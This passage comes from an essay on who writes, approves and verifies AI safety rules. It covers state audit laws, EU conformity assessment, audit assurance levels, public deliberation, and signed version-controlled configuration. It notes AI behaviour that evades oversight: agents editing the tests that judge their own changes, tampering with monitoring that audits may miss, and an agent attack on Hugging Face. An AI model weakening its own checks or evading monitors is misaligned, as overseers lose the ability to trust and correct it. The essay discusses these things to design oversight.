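Critics object to the conflict of interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Abiri argues that companies keep voluntary principles only until they become inconvenient, and that publishing a constitution makes a company transparent but not accountable to the people its model affects.

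The critics' best evidence is Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. The earlier version committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The argument may be right, but the company did not need the public's consent to give up a promise that protected the public. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the rewrite, that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said that it might revise key commitments.

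The companies can point out that insiders held back a finished model at OpenAI and delayed a new one at Anthropic, though no law forced them to. The decision may have cost Anthropic less than one would expect, since its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, but the company couldn't have counted on that.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic's policy states that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. Until such bodies exist, it makes sense to give an internal board more authority to add restrictions than to remove them. The board can stop a model or tighten a rule on its own, because it often learns of a danger first and a mistake mainly wastes time and money. But its approval alone should not be enough to loosen a rule that protects people outside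 the company.

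## Outside verifiers, regulators and the public

An outside body can write a safety invariant, approve one the developer wrote, or check whether the system satisfies one. Writing and approving are forms of ratification, while checking is verification, which is all that most outside bodies do.

Suppose an outside auditor samples a thousand of the retailer's refunds and finds none above 200 euros without a person's approval. If the retailer then raised the limit to 2,000 euros, the auditor could test refunds against the new limit and again report no violations. A customer or shareholder who reads "independently audited" may wrongly believe that an outsider has judged the limit sensible.

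### Illinois audits companies against their own rules

Illinois was the first US state to make AI developers hire outside auditors. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028 such a company must publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The company chooses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the framework must describe how it defines them.

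The auditor may see whatever is reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the Act and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

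All this may do a lot to keep companies honest about their own rules, but a company can also change those rules. It must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, along with a justification, but nobody outside the company has to approve the change. A company could raise a danger threshold in March, publish its reasons in April and pass its audit in December. The Act also covers only models above the computing threshold, so it would not cover a capable model trained with less computing power.

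California's earlier law on frontier models, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act have similar frameworks but require no audit. There is a respectable argument for temporarily leaving the rules to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) explains that AI changes so fast that a state that acts early may entrench ineffective policies, while a state that waits may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk practices, and it gives government bodies power to verify their claims. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better rules. In the meantime, this argument gives the public no reason to treat a company's threshold as approved.

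### What California took out of SB 813

An independent verification organization (IVO) is an expert body outside the developer that assesses whether an AI system meets stated criteria. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a process for the state to designate such organizations. Earlier versions of the bill would have given outsiders much more authority.

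CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the digests of those versions. In one version, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify the safety of AI models under requirements the bodies wrote themselves. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The bodies would have been full approvers, and the legal protection would have given developers a strong motive to seek out the most lenient one.

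A later version of the bill relied instead on a new state commission. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would write minimum standards based on California law and advanced standards based on emerging best practice. Amendments of 24 August removed the commission and its standards, and BSA, the software industry's trade association, welcomed the change.

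The final law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, concerns the verifiers and leaves the rules for AI systems alone. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish requirements for applicants, criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them. That deadline applies to the agency's paperwork, so the first designations could come later. The main provisions on independence are these:

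- The agency must consider whether an applicant is free of operational and management dependence on the companies it assesses.
- A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.
- A verifier must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence.
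- Conflicts of interest, misstatements and lapses in cybersecurity are among the grounds the agency must consider for suspension.

Developers do not have to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors more widely. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI systems' compliance with California law must first join a state register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that this bill also became milder in the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way, so they may apply as soon as it ends. The law keeps a general ban on interests that would reasonably be expected to impair an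 auditor's independence.

According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both measures and called for mandatory national requirements. BSA opposed the measures because California would build its own auditing regime before national and international standards were ready. BSA has a fair point about cost, but if a state waits for finished standards, the companies may already have settled who the verifiers are and how they work by then.

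A California designation will therefore be evidence that a verifier is competent, but not that anyone has approved the rule it verifies. The verifier still has some influence over the rule through its choice of measurements. If a retailer's invariant limits "refunds" and the verifier decides to count store vouchers as refunds, it has filled a gap the approver left. The head of payments should accept or reject that choice, since it changes what the limit forbids.

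### Other states and Congress

Connecticut comes closer to outside ratification. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a law passed there in May 2026 lets the state select up to five verifiers for a pilot in which they assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. The paper favours the same division of labour, in which lawmakers decide which systems need independent verification and verifiers do not decide which risks call for regulation. A verifier that could decide this would have an interest in finding more risks to verify.

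Virginia has commissioned a study that should lead to a recommended licensing law in 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. An Ohio bill would offer verifiers a voluntary licence. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require federally licensed verifiers to assess large developers every six months to check that they are mitigating catastrophic risks. Six months is a long interval for a product that may change every few weeks, but the interval in Illinois is a year.

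### A federal veto without a published rule

The US government can also review models before release. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that created a voluntary review process for new frontier models, as Latham & Watkins note. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order provides for government access up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

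On paper, the government only has early access to models, but in practice it has acted as an approver with a veto. It does not depend on developers for money, and it can act on secret intelligence that no private verifier would see. But ratification needs a stated condition, and a decision to block or release one model does not supply one. The Information reported in early November that officials would not explain how the reviews work (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A developer whose model passes learns only that the government did not object on that occasion. Neither the developer nor the public can tell which change to the model would have led to a different decision.

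A government may also want things from a developer besides safety. Earlier in the year, the same administration had been in dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. An outside approver with that much power should have to publish the condition it applies, with sensitive details removed if necessary, so that people can tell a safety decision from a bargaining move.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

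The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides the work among several bodies. Legislators wrote general requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as effective human oversight. Standards organizations turn these into technical standards, and a system that meets the standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The system then undergoes a conformity assessment, a check before it goes on the market. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

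Providers assess many AI systems themselves. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a bank that builds an AI system to judge whether people deserve credit assesses it without an outside body. Systems for biometric identification may need assessment by a notified body, an organization that a member state has designated for this work. The provider can avoid this by applying the official standards in full, if they exist. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the procedures that already apply to those products.

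A notified body does more than an Illinois auditor. It examines the provider's technical documentation, including how the provider manages risks, and can refuse a certificate. It must also assess later changes that could affect compliance. Article 9 requires that the risks remaining after all precautions be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgment first. A notified body that rejects the judgment has in effect refused to approve the provider's invariant. Article 31 requires the body to be independent of the provider and its competitors, but the provider usually chooses the body.

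Suppose the retailer's agent switched from issuing refunds to deciding which customers could buy on credit. The agent's rules would then fall under the Act, but the retailer could still be the only party that checked them, so it should not tell customers that "the EU" had approved the agent.

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission can evaluate such a model itself and can require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. A panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to dangers, and *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 of them in June. The developer still writes the first version of its own risk thresholds, so the Commission mainly has the power to override a bad rule and has no duty to approve each rule before it takes effect.

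### Levels of assurance for frontier AI audits

The value of a body that only checks compliance depends heavily on what it is allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. For this purpose, a frontier developer is one whose models are at most about a year behind the best.

| Level | Time | What the auditors can use | What could still escape them | Rough cost |
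|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its ordinary interface, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
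| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

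An auditor could honestly claim more at each higher level. At AAL-1, it might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, it could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. It would need AAL-3 to rule out large undisclosed training runs. Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are loose, and the two upper levels were not feasible when they wrote in January 2026. They recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones.

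The independence rules also get stricter at each level. At AAL-1 an auditor mainly discloses its conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, disclosed terms of engagement, and limits on how much of an auditor's revenue may come from one source. At AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body can inspect the audit itself. In the longer run, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that supervises the accountants of US public companies.

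Several of the proposal's many co-authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and would probably gain business from it. That is no reason to dismiss the proposal, because its levels make weak audits easier to recognise, which would not benefit a firm that wants to sell weak audits.

The auditors would verify the developer's claims and evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Comparison with best practice can show that a company's threshold is far looser than its rivals', but not that the whole industry's thresholds are too loose. The auditor's opinion also would not put a better threshold into force. Ratification needs someone with that authority, and an audit at AAL-2 or above could give that person much better evidence than the company's own summary.

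Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes tying every finding to a particular system version, set of tools, group of users and purpose. A finding about the retailer's agent should therefore lapse on the day the agent gains a tool for issuing vouchers, even if the certificate has eleven months left.

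### Who pays the verifier

Illinois and California both let the audited company pay its auditor and forbid it from making the payment depend on the result. This prevents the most obvious form of bribery, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the company. Under the Illinois Act, the developer picks the auditor every year.

AI developers can also pay outside verifiers in free services. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of credits for running OpenAI's models, as Stan reports, and OpenAI provided the credits free. METR's analysis also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

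By supplying the credits, OpenAI gained potential influence over the size of the inquiry, because an investigator who needs another $100,000 of computing has to ask the company under investigation. The choice of model raises a separate concern, about independence from the system rather than from the developer. A related model might overlook the same things as the model it was studying, or describe that model's actions too charitably. Neither concern shows that METR reached a wrong conclusion. Without credits, an investigator might have had to read a small sample of the records by hand, which could well have been worse. But a fund that bought the computing for the investigator would have removed the first concern, and repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have reduced the second.

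According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators with employee-like privileges. These evaluators can see far more than an outsider on a three-week contract, but they depend on the company for desks, logins and perhaps permission to publish. Disputes over publication have already begun.

How much does the source of the money matter? The best evidence comes from pollution inspections. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed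 several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent a separate team to repeat a random sample of the measurements, which are known as back-checks.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution. The back-checks put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

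Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, in which the plant no longer chose and paid them. This is the most useful detail for anyone who chooses verifiers by reputation, because it shows that the same firm's honesty can vary with who chooses and pays it.

The trial has limits as a guide to AI auditing. It tested the changes as a package, so it does not show how much central payment would achieve alone. A second team can measure a chimney's dust emissions again, but two competent AI evaluators may disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability. Gujarat had many interchangeable auditors, whereas few organizations can audit a frontier model, so random assignment would offer less protection. The Gujarat auditors also checked compliance with a limit the state had already set, and even honest measurements would not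 have shown whether that limit was right.

The package could still work for narrow invariants. Suppose ten retailers pay into a fund run by their trade association, which draws an auditor for each of them by lot, and a second auditor repeats one in five of the findings at random. If an auditor has falsified n findings, the chance that at least one comes up for repetition is roughly

1 − 0.8ⁿ

The chance of catching a single false finding is only 20 percent, but the chance of catching at least one of ten is about 89 percent. Back-checks are therefore likely to expose an auditor who is habitually lenient, but they can easily miss a single favour on the most important finding, so the second auditor should always repeat the most important findings and sample the rest.

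When the outside body judges drafts instead of measuring refunds, back-checks don't work because there is no measurement to repeat. The fund's manager can instead test the body by planting faults in the drafts, the same check used for a single expert.

### Asking the public

An auditor cannot settle how much risk people should have to bear from a general-purpose model that millions use. Public participation is meant to supply an answer with more authority than a company's own.

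The best-known experiment is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants contributed more than 1,100 statements, and the researchers turned those with broad support into principles and trained a model on them. The principles overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own at the time. The resulting model showed less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on Anthropic's principles, and did about as well on language and mathematics.

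This showed that a company can train a usable model on publicly sourced rules. It fell short of ratification because the public had no power to put the rules into force. The researchers also chose the participants, screened the statements, merged similar ones and worded the final text. This work is necessary, but whoever does it can change the outcome without altering any votes. OpenAI later asked more than 1,000 people in several countries about its Model Spec, but decided itself which suggestions to adopt. Both exercises were consultations, and companies should describe them that way.

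Under a participatory "living constitution", members of the public would keep proposing amendments as people found new uses for a model. This suits a technology that changes every few months, but it also gives organized groups many chances to push a change through when few others are paying attention. For a safety invariant, it would be wise to let a small panel propose a tighter rule at any time but require a larger, freshly drawn panel for a looser one.

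In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), Gilad Abiri proposes that citizens deliberate on a constitution for AI and that "AI Courts" build up case law on what it means. Each ruling would serve as a worked example for training. No independent body currently interprets AI constitutions, so such a court would fill a gap. For example, a court could decide whether two people who share a household account count as one customer under the retailer's rule that no customer may see another customer's data. Testers could then turn the ruling into a test the agent must pass.

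A court could hear only a tiny fraction of the disputes that a widely used model produces, so it would have to pick those that affect many people. It would also need the power to compel the developer. If the company could ignore a ruling or immediately rewrite the clause, the court's role would be only advisory. Courts in different countries could also issue conflicting rulings about the same model, with no obvious way to decide between them.

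If a government ran the process, it would face a free speech objection, because a state that approves a chatbot's values may use that power to favour its own opinions. This objection has legal force in the United States. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a social media platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to display, and that a state may not override those choices to create its preferred balance of views. It is less clear whether a chatbot's answers deserve the same protection. In 2025, at an early stage of Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

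The objection is strong against a rule on how a model should discuss abortion or immigration, but it has little force against rules that govern actions, such as a ban on an agent paying out more than 200 euros without approval, copying itself to another server or editing its own permissions. A public approver should therefore begin with invariants about what systems do. A rule that a model must refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent falls in between, because it restricts words to prevent an act, and a government would need to draft it narrowly.

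### Expertise and consent

One reason to leave invariants to experts is that most people find it hard to tell what a set of constraints allows, as Siu and colleagues' experiment showed. A large public vote would not correct an error that most voters share. Many people seem willing to rely on experts. *Key Institutional Considerations* reports a survey by Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organizations, in which 56 percent of Americans would entrust the development of guardrails to independent experts. Experts can also act quickly and keep secrets that a public process would have to disclose.

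A less familiar reason for caution about public votes is that an approver should be independent of the system being evaluated, and the public may not be. Voters might well ask a chatbot to explain the proposed rules for chatbots, and persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that its answers could sway them. A public process therefore needs sessions in which people learn the arguments from other people and from documents that someone has checked.

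The case for public consent starts from the fact that experts can estimate a risk without having any right to impose it. A panel of toxicologists and engineers might agree, correctly, that a proposed threshold leaves a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a serious accident, but the people exposed to that risk might not accept it in return for better medicines and cheaper software. Experts also have their own values and interests, and those who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 percent of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Companies that weigh speed against safety on the public's behalf may therefore be making a trade-off the public would reject.

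Much of the conflict goes away if each group decides the part it can judge. Ireland did something similar when it reconsidered its constitutional ban on abortion. A Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen members and a judge heard experts over several weekends and recommended a change. Parliament then drafted the wording, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. For an AI invariant, a randomly chosen panel could use cases written in plain language to decide how much risk is acceptable and in exchange for what. Experts would then draft a condition that keeps the risk below that level, and the panel would review what the draft allows and forbids before an elected body puts it into force. If the experts concluded that no workable condition could meet the panel's level, they would have to tell the panel instead of quietly choosing a higher one.

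That procedure would take months and be absurd for a refund limit. The retailer could use a smaller version for its rule on customers' data, because the head of payments cannot consent on her customers' behalf. It might choose 30 customers at random, pay them for a day, and show them a dozen awkward cases, such as the shared household account. It should agree in advance to publish their answers and to explain any it does not follow. Thirty people cannot speak for every customer, but they may raise an objection that no employee has thought of.

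### What to ask an outside body

Before relying on an outside body's approval, the retailer or anyone else should put these questions to it and ask for written answers.

1. **Did you judge the rule, or only compliance with it?** Ask for the exact wording of the invariant. If the body took the developer's limit as given, somebody else still has to ratify the limit.
2. **Who chose you, and who can replace you?** A verifier whom the developer can drop next year has a reason to be agreeable this year.
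3. **What have you received from the developer?** The answer should include free computing, software credits, office space and the prospect of later work, as well as fees.
4. **What did you see for yourself?** Have the body mark each finding as something it observed, something it sampled or something the developer told it.
5. **Did the evaluated system, or a related model, prepare or analyse any of the evidence?** If so, ask which findings somebody repeated without it.
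6. **Can you publish a bad result without the developer's permission?** The contract should answer this, because a promise made before the bad result may not survive it.
7. **Which version, tools and uses does your finding cover, and what would end it?** A finding with no end condition will outlive the system it describes.
8. **Who checks your work?** Look for repeated measurements, planted faults or an accreditor that has actually suspended someone.
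9. **What happens if you refuse?** If the developer can launch anyway, the body is an adviser, however thorough its report.
10. **How did the people who bear the risk have a say?** An outside body can be independent of both the system and the developer and still have no authority to accept a danger on behalf of strangers.

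## Version-controlled configuration as the record of approval

Suppose the head of payments, a review board and an outside body have all approved a refund limit of 200 euros. The refund agent is still bound only by the limit its payment gate loads, which may not be 200 euros. Engineers usually address this by keeping the rules in a version-controlled configuration file that the gate reads. Some would go further and treat the file as the approver, so that a rule counts as ratified once it is in the official copy.

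### Can a file approve anything?

Version control software such as Git stores every version of a set of files, called a repository. Each saved change is called a commit. People prepare changes on separate lines of work called branches. Merging a change adds it to the main branch, from which the company's systems take their rules.

There is a good case for treating the merge as the moment of ratification. A signed memo can exist in two versions, and a limit agreed at a meeting may reach the software months later or with a wrong digit. With a configuration file, only the merged version is in force, and anyone with access can look up who approved it. Nobody has to interpret the limit later, because the gate compares each refund with the number that the head of payments approved.

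That last advantage applies more to numbers than to sentences. *CrossAudit*, in which one AI audits another's scientific work, gave two AI auditors the same rulebook and the same 30 synthetic pieces of work, 10 of them free of planted defects. One rule required a unit and a source for "each numeric entry". An auditor based on Anthropic's Claude raised no blocking objection to the 10 clean pieces. An auditor based on OpenAI's gpt-5.1 blocked all 10, and many of its objections seem to have followed the letter of that rule. This was a single exploratory run, but it shows that two readers of the same text can disagree about a rule.

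A file also has only the authority of whoever may merge changes to it. If an intern with merge permission changes 200 to 2,000, the gate will enforce the new number just as it would if the head of payments had chosen it. A merge therefore ratifies an invariant only if the company has already decided who may approve the invariant and has agreed that they do so by merging.

A file can still make the approver's work much easier. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a file that lists the risky parts of a software project and the evidence that AI-assisted changes to them need. The project's maintainers still decide what to accept. In an experiment, 15 reviewers identified the exact risk level in 37 of 38 cases with materials based on the file, compared with 15 of 37 without them.

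### One change, from proposal to payment gate

The retailer's rules are at version 7, which limits unapproved refunds to 200 euros per order but ignores store vouchers. The head of payments wants vouchers to count. The new file would read:

```
version: 8
refund_limit_per_order_eur: 200
vouchers_count: true
```

The retailer keeps its repository on GitHub, a hosting service. A drafter opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change. It shows the old and new lines side by side, so the approver doesn't misunderstand what would change. The drafter also attaches the test results and a replay of last year's refunds. A pull request alone doesn't prevent anyone from editing the main branch directly.

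GitHub then asks the owners of the changed file to review the proposal. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that a repository can list owners for each file or folder, and that a company can require an owner's approval before a merge. The head of payments owns the rules file, so a colleague who approves changes to the website cannot approve this one. GitHub uses the list already on the branch that would receive the change, so editing the list in a proposal does not change who must review that proposal. The list also needs an owner, and the retailer has chosen the finance director.

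If a file has two owners, however, either one can approve a change alone. The retailer wants both the head of payments and a security engineer to approve, since they judge different things. It can put the limit in one file and the engineer's statement about enforcement in another, give each file one owner, and have an automatic check reject any proposal that updates only one of the files.

These reviews matter only if nobody can avoid them, so the retailer protects the main branch. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes one setting that requires an approved pull request for every change and another that cancels an approval if someone alters the proposal afterwards. Without the second setting, a drafter could get a limit of 200 approved and change it to 2,000 just before the merge. By default, protection also blocks force pushes, which can overwrite a branch's history.

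The drafter signs the commit with a private key, and GitHub checks the signature. Git lets people enter any author name, so without this step someone could submit a change under the name of the head of payments. The signature identifies the key but doesn't show whether its owner understood the change.

Everything so far depends on GitHub and on whoever administers the retailer's account there. The retailer therefore adds a threshold signature, which requires a minimum number of key holders. The head of payments, the security engineer and the finance director each keep a key on a separate device, and the gate accepts a rules file only if any two of them have signed it. (Strictly, a threshold signature is a single signature made from shares of one key, but a gate that checks for two separate signatures gives the same protection here.) One stolen key is not enough to change the rules, and one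 holder's holiday doesn't block a change. If each key has a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percent. If all three keys are on one laptop, it is 5 percent again. The threshold also doesn't specify which two people sign. The engineer and the finance director could sign without the head of payments, so the retailer still needs the required reviewers.

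The holders sign the file's content hash, a short code computed from every character in the file. With the common SHA-256 method, changing 200 to 201 gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. The signed hash therefore exposes any swap or edit between the signing and the gate. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) applies the idea to the files that instruct coding agents. An installer compares each file's hash with a list of approved hashes, and each new log entry stores the hash of the previous one, so a later edit to an entry breaks the chain.

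Before the gate loads version 8, it computes the file's hash and checks it against the signed one. If they differ, the gate rejects the file and keeps its current rules. This stops someone from bypassing GitHub by editing the file on the server. The gate should also record the version number with each decision, as the safety component does in Malomgré and Simoens (2026), *The Alignment Flywheel*. An auditor can then see which rules applied to a particular refund in June.

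One gap remains, because version 7 is also genuine. Two key holders signed it in March, and its hash still matches. An attacker, or an employee restoring a backup, could put it back, and the agent could again issue vouchers outside the limit. The gate therefore remembers v_max, the highest version number it has accepted, and applies this condition to every file f:

load(f) ⇒ signed(hash(f)) ∧ version(f) ≥ v_max

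Malomgré and Simoens include such anti-rollback checks but also want operators to be able to undo a bad update quickly. The retailer can do both by reissuing the old text as version 9 with new signatures, subject to its rules for loosening an invariant. The agent must not be able to write to where the gate stores v_max.

All of these steps protect a bad rule just as well as a good one.

### The changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

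Elon Musk's company xAI had several problems in 2025 with the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, the standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's message. Changing a system prompt can change a safety rule. In its August risk management framework, xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards and says they enforce its policy on refusing harmful requests.

In February, users noticed that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who had joined the company, and that he said xAI reverted the change once people pointed it out. In a post that Simon Willison quotes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation.

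Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should because users could see the prompt. That visibility exposed the change, but only after it had taken effect. A required reviewer could have stopped it beforehand.

By May, xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but someone bypassed it. According to the company's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South Africa race relations freakout*, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Users who asked about unrelated matters got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa.

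xAI announced three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or explain how the change got past review, so outsiders cannot tell which protection failed. If an administrator used an exemption, removing the exemption would have helped. If someone edited the prompt on a server, a hash check would have been the better defence.

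The problem in July arose outside the published prompt. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to other code late on 7 July brought back outdated instructions. They were live for 16 hours, during which Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. xAI experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, one of which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. In a letter to lawmakers obtained by Jewish Insider, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, wrote that the underlying model was unaffected and that the company had added pre-release tests.

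Reviewing changes to the prompt file would not have caught the faulty update, because that update changed code that supplied instructions to the bot. A hash or version check could have caught it only by covering all the instructions the model received. If the retailer's agent gets its rules from several files, the check should cover all of them.

Willison found that the line about political correctness did not appear in the history of the prompts xAI had published. xAI was updating that public repository by hand, so the published prompts could differ from the ones in use. Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. xAI was still more open about its prompts than OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which disclosed no system prompts for their most advanced systems, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

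### When AI agents propose the changes

In the Grok incidents of February and May, xAI attributed the change to a person acting without approval. AI agents now submit many changes through the normal process, and often nobody else looks at them. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examines 26,999 merged pull requests opened by people and AI agents on GitHub in June and July 2025. It focuses on those that changed both a program and its deployment files, which control how a company tests, packages and installs the program. About 4.5 percent of the agents' pull requests changed both.

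Soualhi and Suleiman sampled similar pull requests from each of two datasets. In one sample, 43.1 percent of 687 pull requests by agents were merged without a comment or review from another person. In the other, 56.2 percent of 80 pull requests by agents were merged this way, compared with 19.0 percent of 79 similar ones by human developers. Agents' unreviewed pull requests were typically merged within about half an hour.

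Among contributors with no right to merge, people reviewed 82.7 percent of pull requests from humans and 63.6 percent of those from agents, so project owners merging their own agents' work can't fully explain the lower review rate. After adjusting for the size of the change and other factors, the odds of review were 63.7 percent lower for agents. That comparison covers pull requests of all kinds, so it doesn't show how much reviewers neglect deployment files in particular.

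Deployment files matter to an approver because they can contain the checks that a change must pass. If an agent changes both a program and the test that judges it, passing the test is not independent evidence that the program works. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend assigning owners to these files, turning off automatic merging for them, and requiring approval from at least one person other than the author. The retailer should therefore protect the refund tests and the gate's settings as strictly as the 200-euro limit.

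The study covers popular open-source projects and agents from mid-2025. It leaves out rejected pull requests and cannot detect reviews in private conversations. A company that pays people to review changes may do better.

Approval can also be missing from the start. Madatha examined 6,145 instruction files for coding agents and found that 58 percent had only one commit in their history and about a tenth were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories. A copied rule may be sensible, but somebody at the new company still has to decide that it suits the new agent.

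### CrossAudit's rulebook

*CrossAudit* uses version control to separate the people and programs that make rules from those that work under them. One AI does research and saves its work in one repository. A second AI, from a different company, audits the work and saves its reports in another repository, which also holds the rulebook. Neither AI can write to the other's repository. Either may propose a new rule, but only the human in charge can put it into force. Changes take effect between rounds of auditing so the standard stays fixed during an audit.

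Every audit produces a receipt that identifies the exact work audited and the versions of the rulebook, the automatic checks and the auditor's instructions. The next piece of work can start only with a valid receipt. The developers want the checks and the auditor's instructions to go through the same human review as the rulebook, because an agent that could edit the checks could weaken a rule without changing its text.

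The person who runs the system could rewrite the history before publishing it or repeat an audit until the work passed. CrossAudit acknowledges this and suggests outside logs that would make such tampering visible. The retailer could send each approved hash to its outside auditor on the day of approval, so nobody inside the company could later replace the record unnoticed.

An AI audit of CrossAudit's own code found that the running system never called the program that verified receipts, and that one check on the rulebook could never fail. The developers fixed both faults. They also warn that publishing a failed audit is not the same as blocking the merge.

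### Failures and their signs

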